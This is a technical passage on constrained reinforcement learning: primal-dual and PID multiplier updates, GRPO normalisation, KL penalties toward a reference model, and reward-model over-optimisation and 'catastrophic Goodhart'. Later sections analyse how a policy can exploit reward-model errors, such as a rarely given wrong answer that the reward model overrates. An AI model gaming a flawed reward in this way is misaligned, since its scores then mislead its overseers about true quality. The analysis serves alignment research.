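Increasing the coefficient a thousandfold cut the share of weights kept by a factor of only about three, so a first guess can easily be far off. Ramirez and colleagues argue that overshooting such a target hurts performance, but all seven networks in the experiment classified at least 99.96% of the training data correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the search is laborious, but it doesn't show that missing the target hurts performance.

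Training with a few fixed coefficients can lose accuracy if none of them is close enough to the value that meets the constraint. In one experiment, a classifier had a target average probability of 70%. Of the 20 fixed coefficients tested, 2.15 came closest to the target, with an average probability of 75% and an accuracy of 74%. When the coefficient was instead adjusted during training, it settled at about 1.83, which was in the gap between two of the tested values, 1 and 2.15. The average probability was then 70% and the accuracy 84%.

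Adjusting the coefficient still requires choosing a step size. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and 15 of them reached the target. The five that failed were the smallest, including zero, which never changes the coefficient. This is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a coefficient, at least in supervised learning. Each step of the classifier's training used all 400 data points, so it measured the constraint without noise, which isn't possible in reinforcement learning.

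### A budget can be audited

Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed coefficients on grounds of accountability. A stated budget is a claim about the trained system that other people can check and contest, whereas a coefficient is not. In the two-action example, raising the budget from 0.3 to 1 would be an obvious relaxation. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.3 switches the policy from never playing A to always playing it, but in a training log the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must treat two groups equally. A team can lower the coefficient, accept a small gap between the groups in return for accuracy, and then report only the accuracy.

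This is a strong argument for stating a budget and testing against it, but a weaker one for any particular training method. A team could publish a budget, train with a fixed coefficient and reject every policy that exceeds the budget. Adjusting the coefficient during training doesn't by itself guarantee that a policy will stay within the budget either. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

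Besides soft preferences, they accept penalties for regularisers and for proxy quantities that have no clear threshold, where a hard limit would impose a cutoff that the problem doesn't have. They also exempt classical penalty methods, such as the hinge and quadratic penalties, which penalise only the violation. They consider it reasonable to keep a familiar method when moderate tuning gives an acceptable trade-off and no limit is non-negotiable.

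### The primal-dual algorithm

The standard way to adjust the coefficient is a primal-dual method, which updates the policy (the primal variable) and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ (the dual variable) in turn. The designer chooses a budget $d$, a step size $\eta$ and a starting value for $\lambda$. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost over the runs to get an estimate $\hat J_C$.
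3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$.
4. Improve the policy on $J_R - \lambda J_C$, and return to step 1.

The third step raises $\lambda$ when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget. It is gradient descent on the Lagrangian, whose slope with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$. Taking the maximum with zero stops $\lambda$ from becoming negative, because a negative $\lambda$ would reward the policy for incurring cost. The fourth step is ordinary penalty training, and setting $\eta = 0$ keeps the penalty coefficient fixed.

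In the two experiments that Ramirez and colleagues timed, adjusting the multiplier lengthened runs by only about 5% in one and 2% in the other. They also note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that the constraint can't be satisfied. Developers use the same update in language-model safety training, where a learned model scores the cost.

Two practical changes are common in deep reinforcement learning, where many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the total reward still to come. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train separate critics for reward and cost, because $\lambda$ can change quickly and make a critic trained on $r - \lambda c$ out of date. They also divide the penalised objective by $1 + \lambda$, which doesn't affect which policy is best but keeps a large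 multiplier from changing the network too much at once.

### Ten rounds of the two-action example

Suppose that step 4 always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, that $\eta = 0.1$, and that $\lambda$ starts at 0.425. Each round of B then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.03, and each round of A raises it by 0.07.

| Round | λ | Policy | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | always B | 0 | 0.395 |
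| 2 | 0.395 | always A | 1 | 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.465 | always B | 0 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 0.435 | always B | 0 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.405 | always B | 0 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.375 | always A | 1 | 0.445 |
| 7 | 0.445 | always B | 0 | 0.415 |
| 8 | 0.415 | always B | 0 | 0.385 |
| 9 | 0.385 | always A | 1 | 0.455 |
| 10 | 0.455 | always B | 0 | 0.425 |

After ten rounds $\lambda$ returns to 0.425, and the cycle repeats. The policy plays A in three of the ten rounds, so the average cost is 0.3 and the average reward is 0.72, the same as for the constrained optimum. But no single policy in the cycle has a cost of 0.3. A smaller $\eta$ would shrink the swings in $\lambda$ but not the swings in the policy, because policies tie only at exactly $\lambda = 0.4$.

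Averaging the multiplier over the cycle doesn't help, because retraining with it fixed at its mean of 0.42 would produce a policy that never plays A.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Training saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and the designer usually deploys one of them. In the example, deploying the last one makes the result depend on when training stops. If it stops at round 9, the deployed policy always plays A, and its cost is more than three times the budget. If it stops one round later, the deployed policy always plays B.

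The designer could keep the highest-reward checkpoint that is within budget. This is B, whose reward is 0.12 below the constrained optimum. Drawing a checkpoint from the cycle at random for each run achieves the optimum's average reward of 0.72, but three runs in ten would still have a cost of 1.

Smoothed training curves can hide these swings. A curve averaged over ten rounds would show a steady cost of 0.3 and reward of 0.72, although no checkpoint has either value. Real training changes the policy a little at a time, so its swings are usually milder, but they can still matter, as they did for the tuned primal-dual method that Wolf and colleagues tested.

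Noise in the cost estimate can also make a policy appear to comply when it does not. Suppose a policy plays A with probability 0.35 and the designer estimates its cost from 100 decisions. The estimate will be 0.30 or lower about one time in six. Out of 20 such checkpoints, three or four would appear to comply by luck, and a designer who picks the best-looking compliant checkpoint may well pick one of those. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new runs removes this selection effect.

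### Damping the oscillation with PID control

When each round changes the policy only slightly, the multiplier can still oscillate, for a different reason. It rises as long as the cost is above budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. It is then too high, and the cost falls well below the budget before the multiplier comes back down. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost for touching hazards.

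The two-action example shows the mechanism if $p$, the probability of A, changes at a rate equal to the slope of the penalised reward, and $\lambda$ changes in proportion to the violation:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.4 - \lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha\,(p - 0.3).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -\alpha\,(p - 0.3),$$

which is the equation for a weight on a spring without friction. With $\alpha = 0.04$, $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.35$ at the start, $p$ swings between 0.05 and 0.55 forever, and each full swing takes about 31 units of time. Quadrupling $\alpha$ halves both the size of the swings and their duration.

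Adding $\beta\,(p - 0.3)$ to the multiplier supplies the missing friction:

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} + \beta\,\frac{dp}{dt} + \alpha\,(p - 0.3) = 0 .$$

Now $p$ settles at 0.3. In other problems, the curvature of the reward and cost can provide some damping on its own, but here both are linear in $p$, so they provide none.

Stooke and colleagues build on this with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a common technique for keeping a measured quantity at a set level. In each round, they compute

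$$\Delta = \hat J_C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + \Delta), \qquad \partial = \max\big(0,\; \hat J_C - \hat J_C^{\text{prev}}\big),$$

where $\hat J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous round's cost, and set the multiplier to

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

- **Integral term.** $I$ is a running total of past violations, less any slack. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule is the ordinary primal-dual update with step size $K_I$. The integral term has to stay, because when the cost is steady at the budget the other two terms are zero, and only $I$ can hold $\lambda$ at the positive value needed to keep it there.
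- **Proportional term.** $\Delta$ is the current violation. This term responds at once and disappears as soon as the violation does, which damps the oscillation.
- **Derivative term.** $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost. It can raise $\lambda$ while the policy is still within budget, before any violation occurs. When the cost falls, $\partial$ is zero, so the term never resists an improvement.

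The difference in speed shows in an example with a budget of 25, $K_P = 0.05$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.1$. The cost rises from 30 to 35, which brings the running total of cost minus budget to 50. Each term then contributes 0.5, so $\lambda$ is 1.5. If the cost drops to 20 in the next round, the proportional term becomes −0.25, the integral term 0.45 and the derivative term 0, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.2. With the integral term alone, $\lambda$ would have fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45.

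On DoggoGoal2, where a four-legged robot walks to goals among hazards, proportional coefficients of 0.25 and 1 reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise. A larger $K_I$ also suppressed the oscillation but lowered the reward, because the multiplier then jumped between extremes from one round to the next. The proportional term reduced the total violation during training in all four environments Stooke and colleagues compared, as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1. In another Doggo task, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

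Damping works only if the policy changes gradually. If the policy were set to the exact best response in every round, it would still jump between always A and always B, and the extra terms would only change the order of the jumps.

The right values of $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ depend on units, as the shadow price does. If all rewards are ten times larger, all three must be ten times larger to give the same training run. Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that $\lambda = 1$ always gives the two equal influence. On a simple navigation task, multiplying the rewards by 0.1 or 10 changed training dramatically without this rescaling, but hardly at all with it.

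### Fixed and adaptive multipliers compared

An adaptive multiplier isn't obviously better than a well-tuned fixed one. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In four tasks, a small robot had to navigate around hazards, and in the other four, a legged robot had to run forward without exceeding a speed limit.

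One study trained policies on each task with 25 fixed coefficients between 0.1 and 10, and picked the coefficient at which the cost crossed each of two limits. It compared this fixed coefficient with the ordinary primal-dual update and with PID control, using ten training runs of 35 million steps for every setting. The study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours. The following totals are counted over the 16 combinations of task and limit.

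| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest reward among compliant methods |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Primal-dual update | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| PID control | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In the remaining combination, no method met the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is best in every case, and that the ranking can change with the limit even within one task. Many of the individual wins are small compared with the variation between runs. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, for example, the primal-dual update earned a reward of 6.6 and the fixed coefficient earned 5.8, but the standard deviation between runs was about 3.

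The fixed coefficients did poorly even though each came from a sweep of 250 runs. For Hopper, the coefficient chosen for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of 6, and the one chosen for a limit of 400 gave 429. For HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428. This spread would arise if small differences between runs switched the policy from low to high cost, as happens near 0.4 in the two-action example.

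The study is a weak test of PID control. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and $K_D$ at zero. The proportional coefficients that Stooke and colleagues found effective were at least 2,500 times larger, so this version had very little damping. The slow multiplier may also explain the largest violation in the table, an average cost of 27 against a limit of 10.

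The sweeps also show how the value of extra budget varies. On the PointCircle task, reward climbs steeply as the cost rises to about 20 and then levels off, so the shadow price is high below 20 and low above it. On PointButton, the slope is nearly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of 25, flatter until 300 and steep again beyond that. Exact optima of a linear penalty can't produce this last shape, because their shadow price never rises with the budget. The likely cause is imperfect training or the smoothing of the curve.

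Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits, and they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Their figures are averages over ten runs and over the last 5% of training, so a method can comply on average while many of its individual policies, including the final one, do not. This is a reason to consider training with a stricter limit.

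### Normalising rewards within a group

A different problem arises in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for fine-tuning large models without a critic. GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

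If there is a cost as well, the designer can normalise reward and cost separately and then combine them:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_R} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_C} = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\Big[(r_i - \bar r) - \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}\,(c_i - \bar c)\Big].$$

Dividing reward and cost by their respective standard deviations, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$, makes each unit of cost count for $\lambda\,\sigma_R/\sigma_C$ units of reward. If $\sigma_R$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_C$ is 0.05, the effective coefficient is ten times the $\lambda$ the designer set.

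In the two-action example, the rewards of A and B differ by 0.4 and their costs by 1, so the ratio is 0.4 in any group that contains both. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the effective coefficient is only 0.2, so the policy always plays A, whereas without normalisation it would always play B. An adaptive multiplier compensates by settling around 1 instead of 0.4, but a fixed one does not. In larger problems, the ratio also differs from prompt to prompt, so the same $\lambda$ gives different effective coefficients.

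The alternative is to compute $r_i - \lambda c_i$ first and normalise the result. Within a group, a unit of cost then counts for $\lambda$ units of reward, but normalising removes the scale of the combined signal. If one of eight answers with equal rewards violates a constraint at a cost of 1, its advantage is $-\sqrt 7$, about −2.65, for any positive $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ cancels when dividing by the standard deviation. With separate normalisation, it would be $-2.65\,\lambda$. In the two-action example, combining first pushes the policy toward A equally hard at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.39$, then equally hard away from A once $\lambda$ passes 0.4. With separate normalisation, the push is proportional to $1 - \lambda$ and fades as $\lambda$ approaches its optimal value.

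Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, recommend normalising the reward and each cost separately before combining them. They prove that if the designer combines them first, changing one multiplier also changes the weights on the reward and all other costs, because all the terms share a standard deviation. They acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian either, but defend it as the more stable choice.

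Their first test was a small grid world in which the policy had to reach a goal while spending at most 1% of the time on lava and at most 1% with a low battery. With separate normalisation, both violation rates rose toward the limit as the multipliers adjusted. Combining the reward and penalties before normalising drove both rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, although the multipliers were small. In a version with fixed weights, a weight of only 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated stepping on it. The cancellation of $\lambda$ probably explains this, since a policy that earns reward only at the goal will often produce groups with equal rewards.

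The second test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from camera images. Girgis and colleagues set a target of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the correct direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with a serious violation. The corrective scenes in the table start from a disturbed position, and the drivable-area column refers to the ordinary scenes.

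| Training method | Stayed in drivable area | Score, ordinary scenes | Score, corrective scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the score itself | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Multipliers, combined first | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising the terms separately worked better than combining them first on both kinds of scene. Both methods worked better than training on the score directly, because any serious violation sets the score to zero and leaves no useful signal. None of the methods reached 99% on the drivable-area measure in these test scenes. PPO, which does train a critic, did slightly better on the corrective scenes.

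In the third test, language models solved school maths problems and earned reward for short answers, with constraints on correctness and format. For the 7-billion-parameter model, separate normalisation gave 88.7% correct answers, while combining before normalising gave 73.1%. Answers were also about twice as long with separate normalisation. A correctness constraint should have this effect when the reward favours brevity, so the gain comes from enforcing the constraint, not from a policy that is better in every respect.

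### When training is too short for the multiplier to settle

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses separate normalisation to train a robot arm to complete tasks without hitting obstacles. The policy trains inside a video model that predicts what the robot's camera would see, so no real collisions occur. A second network predicts the probability of contact at each step, and the cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. The budget is 0.2 and the multiplier's step size is 0.05.

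On the simulated tasks used for training, the robot completed 53.3% of runs without a collision, compared with 45.0% for the best earlier method. With obstacles in new places, the two methods were practically equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

Adapting the multiplier during training seems to have contributed little to collision-free success, and its starting value mattered far more. In a comparison on one task, with a starting value of 0.3, the full method completed 48% of runs without a collision, against 46% when the multiplier was fixed. The fixed version completed more runs overall (68% against 60%), but more of them involved collisions.

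| Starting λ | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

The update rule can lower the multiplier by at most 0.01 per update, because predicted cost can't go below zero, the budget is 0.2 and the step size is 0.05. Getting from 0.6 to 0.2 therefore takes at least 40 updates, and training lasted only 20 to 100. In such a short run, the starting value acts much like a fixed coefficient that someone has to find by trial and error.

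The chosen checkpoint had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget. If the constrained optimum leaves budget unused, its multiplier is zero. At this cost, however, $\lambda$ would fall by only about 0.005 per update, so it would take about 40 updates to reach zero even from 0.2. The SafeDojo paper also cautions that a low predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint once deployed.

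## What policy results from penalising distance from a reference model?

The penalties discussed so far limit something that happens in the environment, such as a collision. Developers who fine-tune a language model often penalise the distance between the trained policy and a fixed *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a second network that predicts human ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks answers.

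### The tilted optimum

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives the complete answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the reference gives it. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A policy that always gives the same answer, which the reference gives with probability 1/8, is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08 nats, from the reference. The order of the two distributions matters, because the divergence is infinite if the policy ever gives an answer that the reference never gives, but finite if the policy only drops some of the reference's answers.

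Training maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. To find the best policy, define a target distribution

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} .$$

Putting $p_\beta$ into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] + \ln Z ,$$

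and multiplying by $-\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta) .$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $p_\beta$, and the only optimum is $p_\beta$ itself. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that the equivalence also holds for a restricted set of policies, so the best policy a network can represent is the one closest to $p_\beta$ in this divergence. The derivation needs $Z$ to be finite, which it is if the reward has an upper limit.

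For any two answers, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds by a factor that depends only on their difference in reward:

$$\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta} .$$

This policy is called an exponential tilt. It changes smoothly with $\beta$, unlike the penalised optimum in the two-action example, which jumped from always A to always B.

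### A reward of 0 or 1

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the reference is correct 10% of the time. The tilt multiplies the weight of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the optimum succeeds at the rate

$$\mu = \frac{0.1\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{1/\beta}} ,$$

and its distance from the reference is

$$\mu \ln\frac{\mu}{0.1} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{0.9} .$$

| β | Success rate | KL divergence (nats) |
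|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the two terms of the KL formula are 0.68 and −0.27, which sum to 0.41. The divergence can't exceed $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ nats at any $\beta$, because that is the divergence from the reference of a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference. Dymetman calls this policy the *filtered model* and shows that the optimum approaches it as $\beta$ goes to zero.

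By Everett's theorem, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ also has the highest success rate of all policies within 0.41 nats of the reference. A designer could therefore fix a KL budget of 0.41 nats instead of $\beta$ and get the same policy. With a different reference, the two choices would give different policies.

| Reference success rate | With β fixed at 0.5 | With a KL budget of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
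| 1% | 7% success, 0.08 nats | 19% success, β = 0.32 |
| 10% | 45% success, 0.41 nats | 45% success, β = 0.50 |
| 50% | 88% success, 0.33 nats | 92% success, β = 0.42 |
| 90% | 99% success, 0.06 nats | 100% success, budget not used up |

When $\beta$ is fixed, the policy moves least from the reference model on the hardest and easiest prompts. A limit on the divergence lets it move equally far on both, but the limit has no effect on the easiest prompts because the filtered model is only 0.11 nats from the reference. In RLHF, developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes $\beta$ a Lagrange multiplier.

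Dymetman prefers a third option, which is to fix the success rate and calculate $\beta$ from it. A target of 90% requires $\beta = 0.23$ if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, no tilt is needed. The designer first has to estimate the reference's success rate, but a batch of sampled answers is enough for that.

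### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If the reference gives each of $n$ actions probability $1/n$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \ln n - H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Subtracting $\tau$ times this divergence is the same as adding $\tau H(\pi)$, apart from a constant. The bonus that broke ties in the two-action example therefore also tilts the policy, from a starting point where all actions are equally likely.

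In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one network to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They use both a penalty on distance from a pretrained reference and an entropy bonus, though either alone is enough to rule out ties for the best policy.

### How much reward does the tilt lose?

The earlier bound on the bias of a linear penalty applies here too, with the KL divergence as the cost. If $\pi^*$ maximises the reward, the reward of the penalised optimum is at most $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ below that of $\pi^*$, a loss of order $\tau$.

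Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the loss shrinks much faster. In a finite MDP, it is at most of order $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ times a power of $1/\tau$. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the rate is essentially exact.

The exponent $\Delta$ is the least total reward that an agent can lose by taking one suboptimal action and then acting optimally. The penalised optimum chooses a suboptimal action with a probability roughly proportional to $e^{-\text{gap}/\tau}$, where the gap is the total reward that action loses. As $\tau$ falls, the probability of the suboptimal action with the smallest gap shrinks most slowly, so that action determines the rate.

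In the two-action example with no budget, A is 0.4 ahead of B, so $\Delta = 0.4$. With a uniform reference, the loss is $0.4/(1 + e^{0.4/\tau})$.

| τ | Bound of order τ | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.0072 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.00013 |

Halving $\tau$ halves the bound but divides the actual loss by about 54.

The older bound is still useful when the gap is unknown. For any $\tau$, the policy loses $0.28\,\tau$ on a two-action problem with a gap of about $1.28\,\tau$, so no bound that ignores the gap can shrink faster than $\tau$. When the gap is very small, the exponential rate is slow, but the policy loses little reward. If B's reward were 0.99, a policy with $\tau = 0.1$ would choose B 48% of the time and lose only 0.005.

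Müller and Cayci also show that when several policies are optimal, the penalised optimum approaches the one closest to the reference as $\tau$ approaches zero. Distance here is the KL divergence averaged over the states the policy visits. The filtered model is an example. Both results are about exact optima.

### When the reward is wrong

The argument for moving a policy away from the reward optimum is that a learned reward is seldom correct. If the reward were correct, the move could only lose reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states that the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF is to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors should be small.

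Suppose that, one time in a thousand, the reference in the earlier example gives a wrong answer that the reward model mistakenly scores 1.5. The reference still gives a correct answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1. All other answers are wrong and score 0.

| β | Correct | Overrated answer | Reward-model score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
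| 0.5 | 45% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 1.30 | 4.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.50 | 6.86 |

The reward optimum always gives the overrated answer, so it is never correct. The penalised optimum at $\beta = 0.2$ is correct 85% of the time, and here that gain in accuracy far outweighs the lost reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy from switching to the overrated answer because that answer is rare under the reference model, so making it common requires a large KL divergence.

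This pattern is known as over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues recount that Gao and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that the policy's true performance began to fall when it moved too far from the reference. The reward model's score can't be used to detect this decline, because it rises all the way down the table. Finding the best $\beta$ therefore requires another measure of quality, such as having people check a sample of answers.

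A bad answer can also do harm without scoring above the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad answer that scores above the policy's current average. This is a failure of optimisation, because the exact optimum at a small $\beta$ would still favour the best answer.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The protection depends on a policy having to move far from the reference to reach large errors, and Kwa and colleagues prove that a small move can be enough. They consider rewards with a *heavy-tailed* distribution under the reference, meaning that the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Then, for any reward level, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds that level while staying within the limit.

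The construction is simple. Choose a high threshold $x$, let the policy give answers that score above $x$ with probability $10/x$, and otherwise copy the reference. This raises the expected reward by roughly 10 or more. If the reference exceeds $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the cost is approximately

$$\frac{10}{x}\,\ln\frac{10/x}{q(x)} .$$

With the heavy tail $q(x) = e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.09 nats at a threshold of $x = 10{,}000$ and 0.01 nats at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$. With the lighter tail $q(x) = e^{-x}$, it is about 10 nats at both thresholds.

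The result applies to language models because each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true quality of answers is light-tailed, a policy that stays this close to the reference can barely improve it, so nearly all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the formula for the tilted optimum, $Z$ is then infinite at every $\beta$, so no penalised optimum exists and a larger coefficient doesn't create one.

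Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward is true quality plus an independent error, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the penalised optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. They say that independence seems to fail in practice. It fails in the table above, where the error occurs only on a wrong answer, and the true success rate collapses although every reward is at most 1.5. A bounded reward can therefore still lead to ordinary over-optimisation, although it rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

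Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal. Scores on random tokens looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would take the policy 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence that those two models were safe from catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues measured the reward and not its error directly, and other reward models may differ.

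*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes measuring distance with a Rényi divergence, which can give more weight to large increases in probability. One version is $\ln \sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. By this measure, the policy with a threshold of 10,000 and the tail $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ is about 86 nats from the reference, instead of 0.09. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits how much the reward can grow for a class of tails that includes this one. The guarantee covers the reward model's score, so a policy could still exploit moderate errors within the budget.

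Another approach is to correct the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the reward model's average score with a pessimistic one, which is lower when the score is more uncertain. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the deduction is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The designer can set this $\beta$ separately from the one on the policy's KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.5$, if the correct answer's score of 1 was certain, the overrated answer would drop from 1.5 to below it when its standard deviation was above 0.71. The method fails if the reward model's score is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

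### Which tokens change

The KL divergence of a complete answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. GRPO estimates it at each sampled token by

$$u - \ln u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi},$$

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The reward often depends only on the last few tokens, which state the final answer.

Changing the reasoning incurs a penalty at many tokens, while changing the final answer incurs it at only a few. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a lemma from this mismatch in *Don't Peek at the Answer* and conclude that training will tend to change the answer and leave the reasoning alone, which they call answer-only collapse.

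This is especially harmful in the paper's setting, where the model trains without known correct answers. The model answers each maths problem several times, and every attempt that agrees with the majority earns the same reward, whether or not the majority is right. In the paper's experiments, accuracy often rose early and then fell sharply, and the model eventually gave the same final answer to different problems.

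The lemma's proof is informal, and it compares changing the answer alone with collapsing the entire reasoning sequence. The cheapest policy usually does neither. Suppose the reference picks one of two lines of reasoning with equal probability, and the first leads to the answer 7 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. Making the answer 7 every time without changing the reasoning costs

$$0.5\,(-\ln 0.9) + 0.5\,(-\ln 0.1) = 1.20 \text{ nats}.$$

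The filtered model achieves the same with a divergence of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$ nats from the reference model, by choosing the first line of reasoning 90% of the time. An exact optimum would therefore change the reasoning too. The lemma is more convincing as a description of what training easily produces, because a network can raise the probability of one answer on every prompt by changing a single shared parameter.

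The coefficient also matters. Ye and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.005$. Moving all probability to an answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. At that coefficient the penalty is only 0.07, which a reward of 1 for agreement easily outweighs.

The policy's incentives also depend on whether the designer sums or averages the penalty over tokens. If the designer averages it, the same change from the reference model adds a tenth as much to the penalty in an answer ten times as long.

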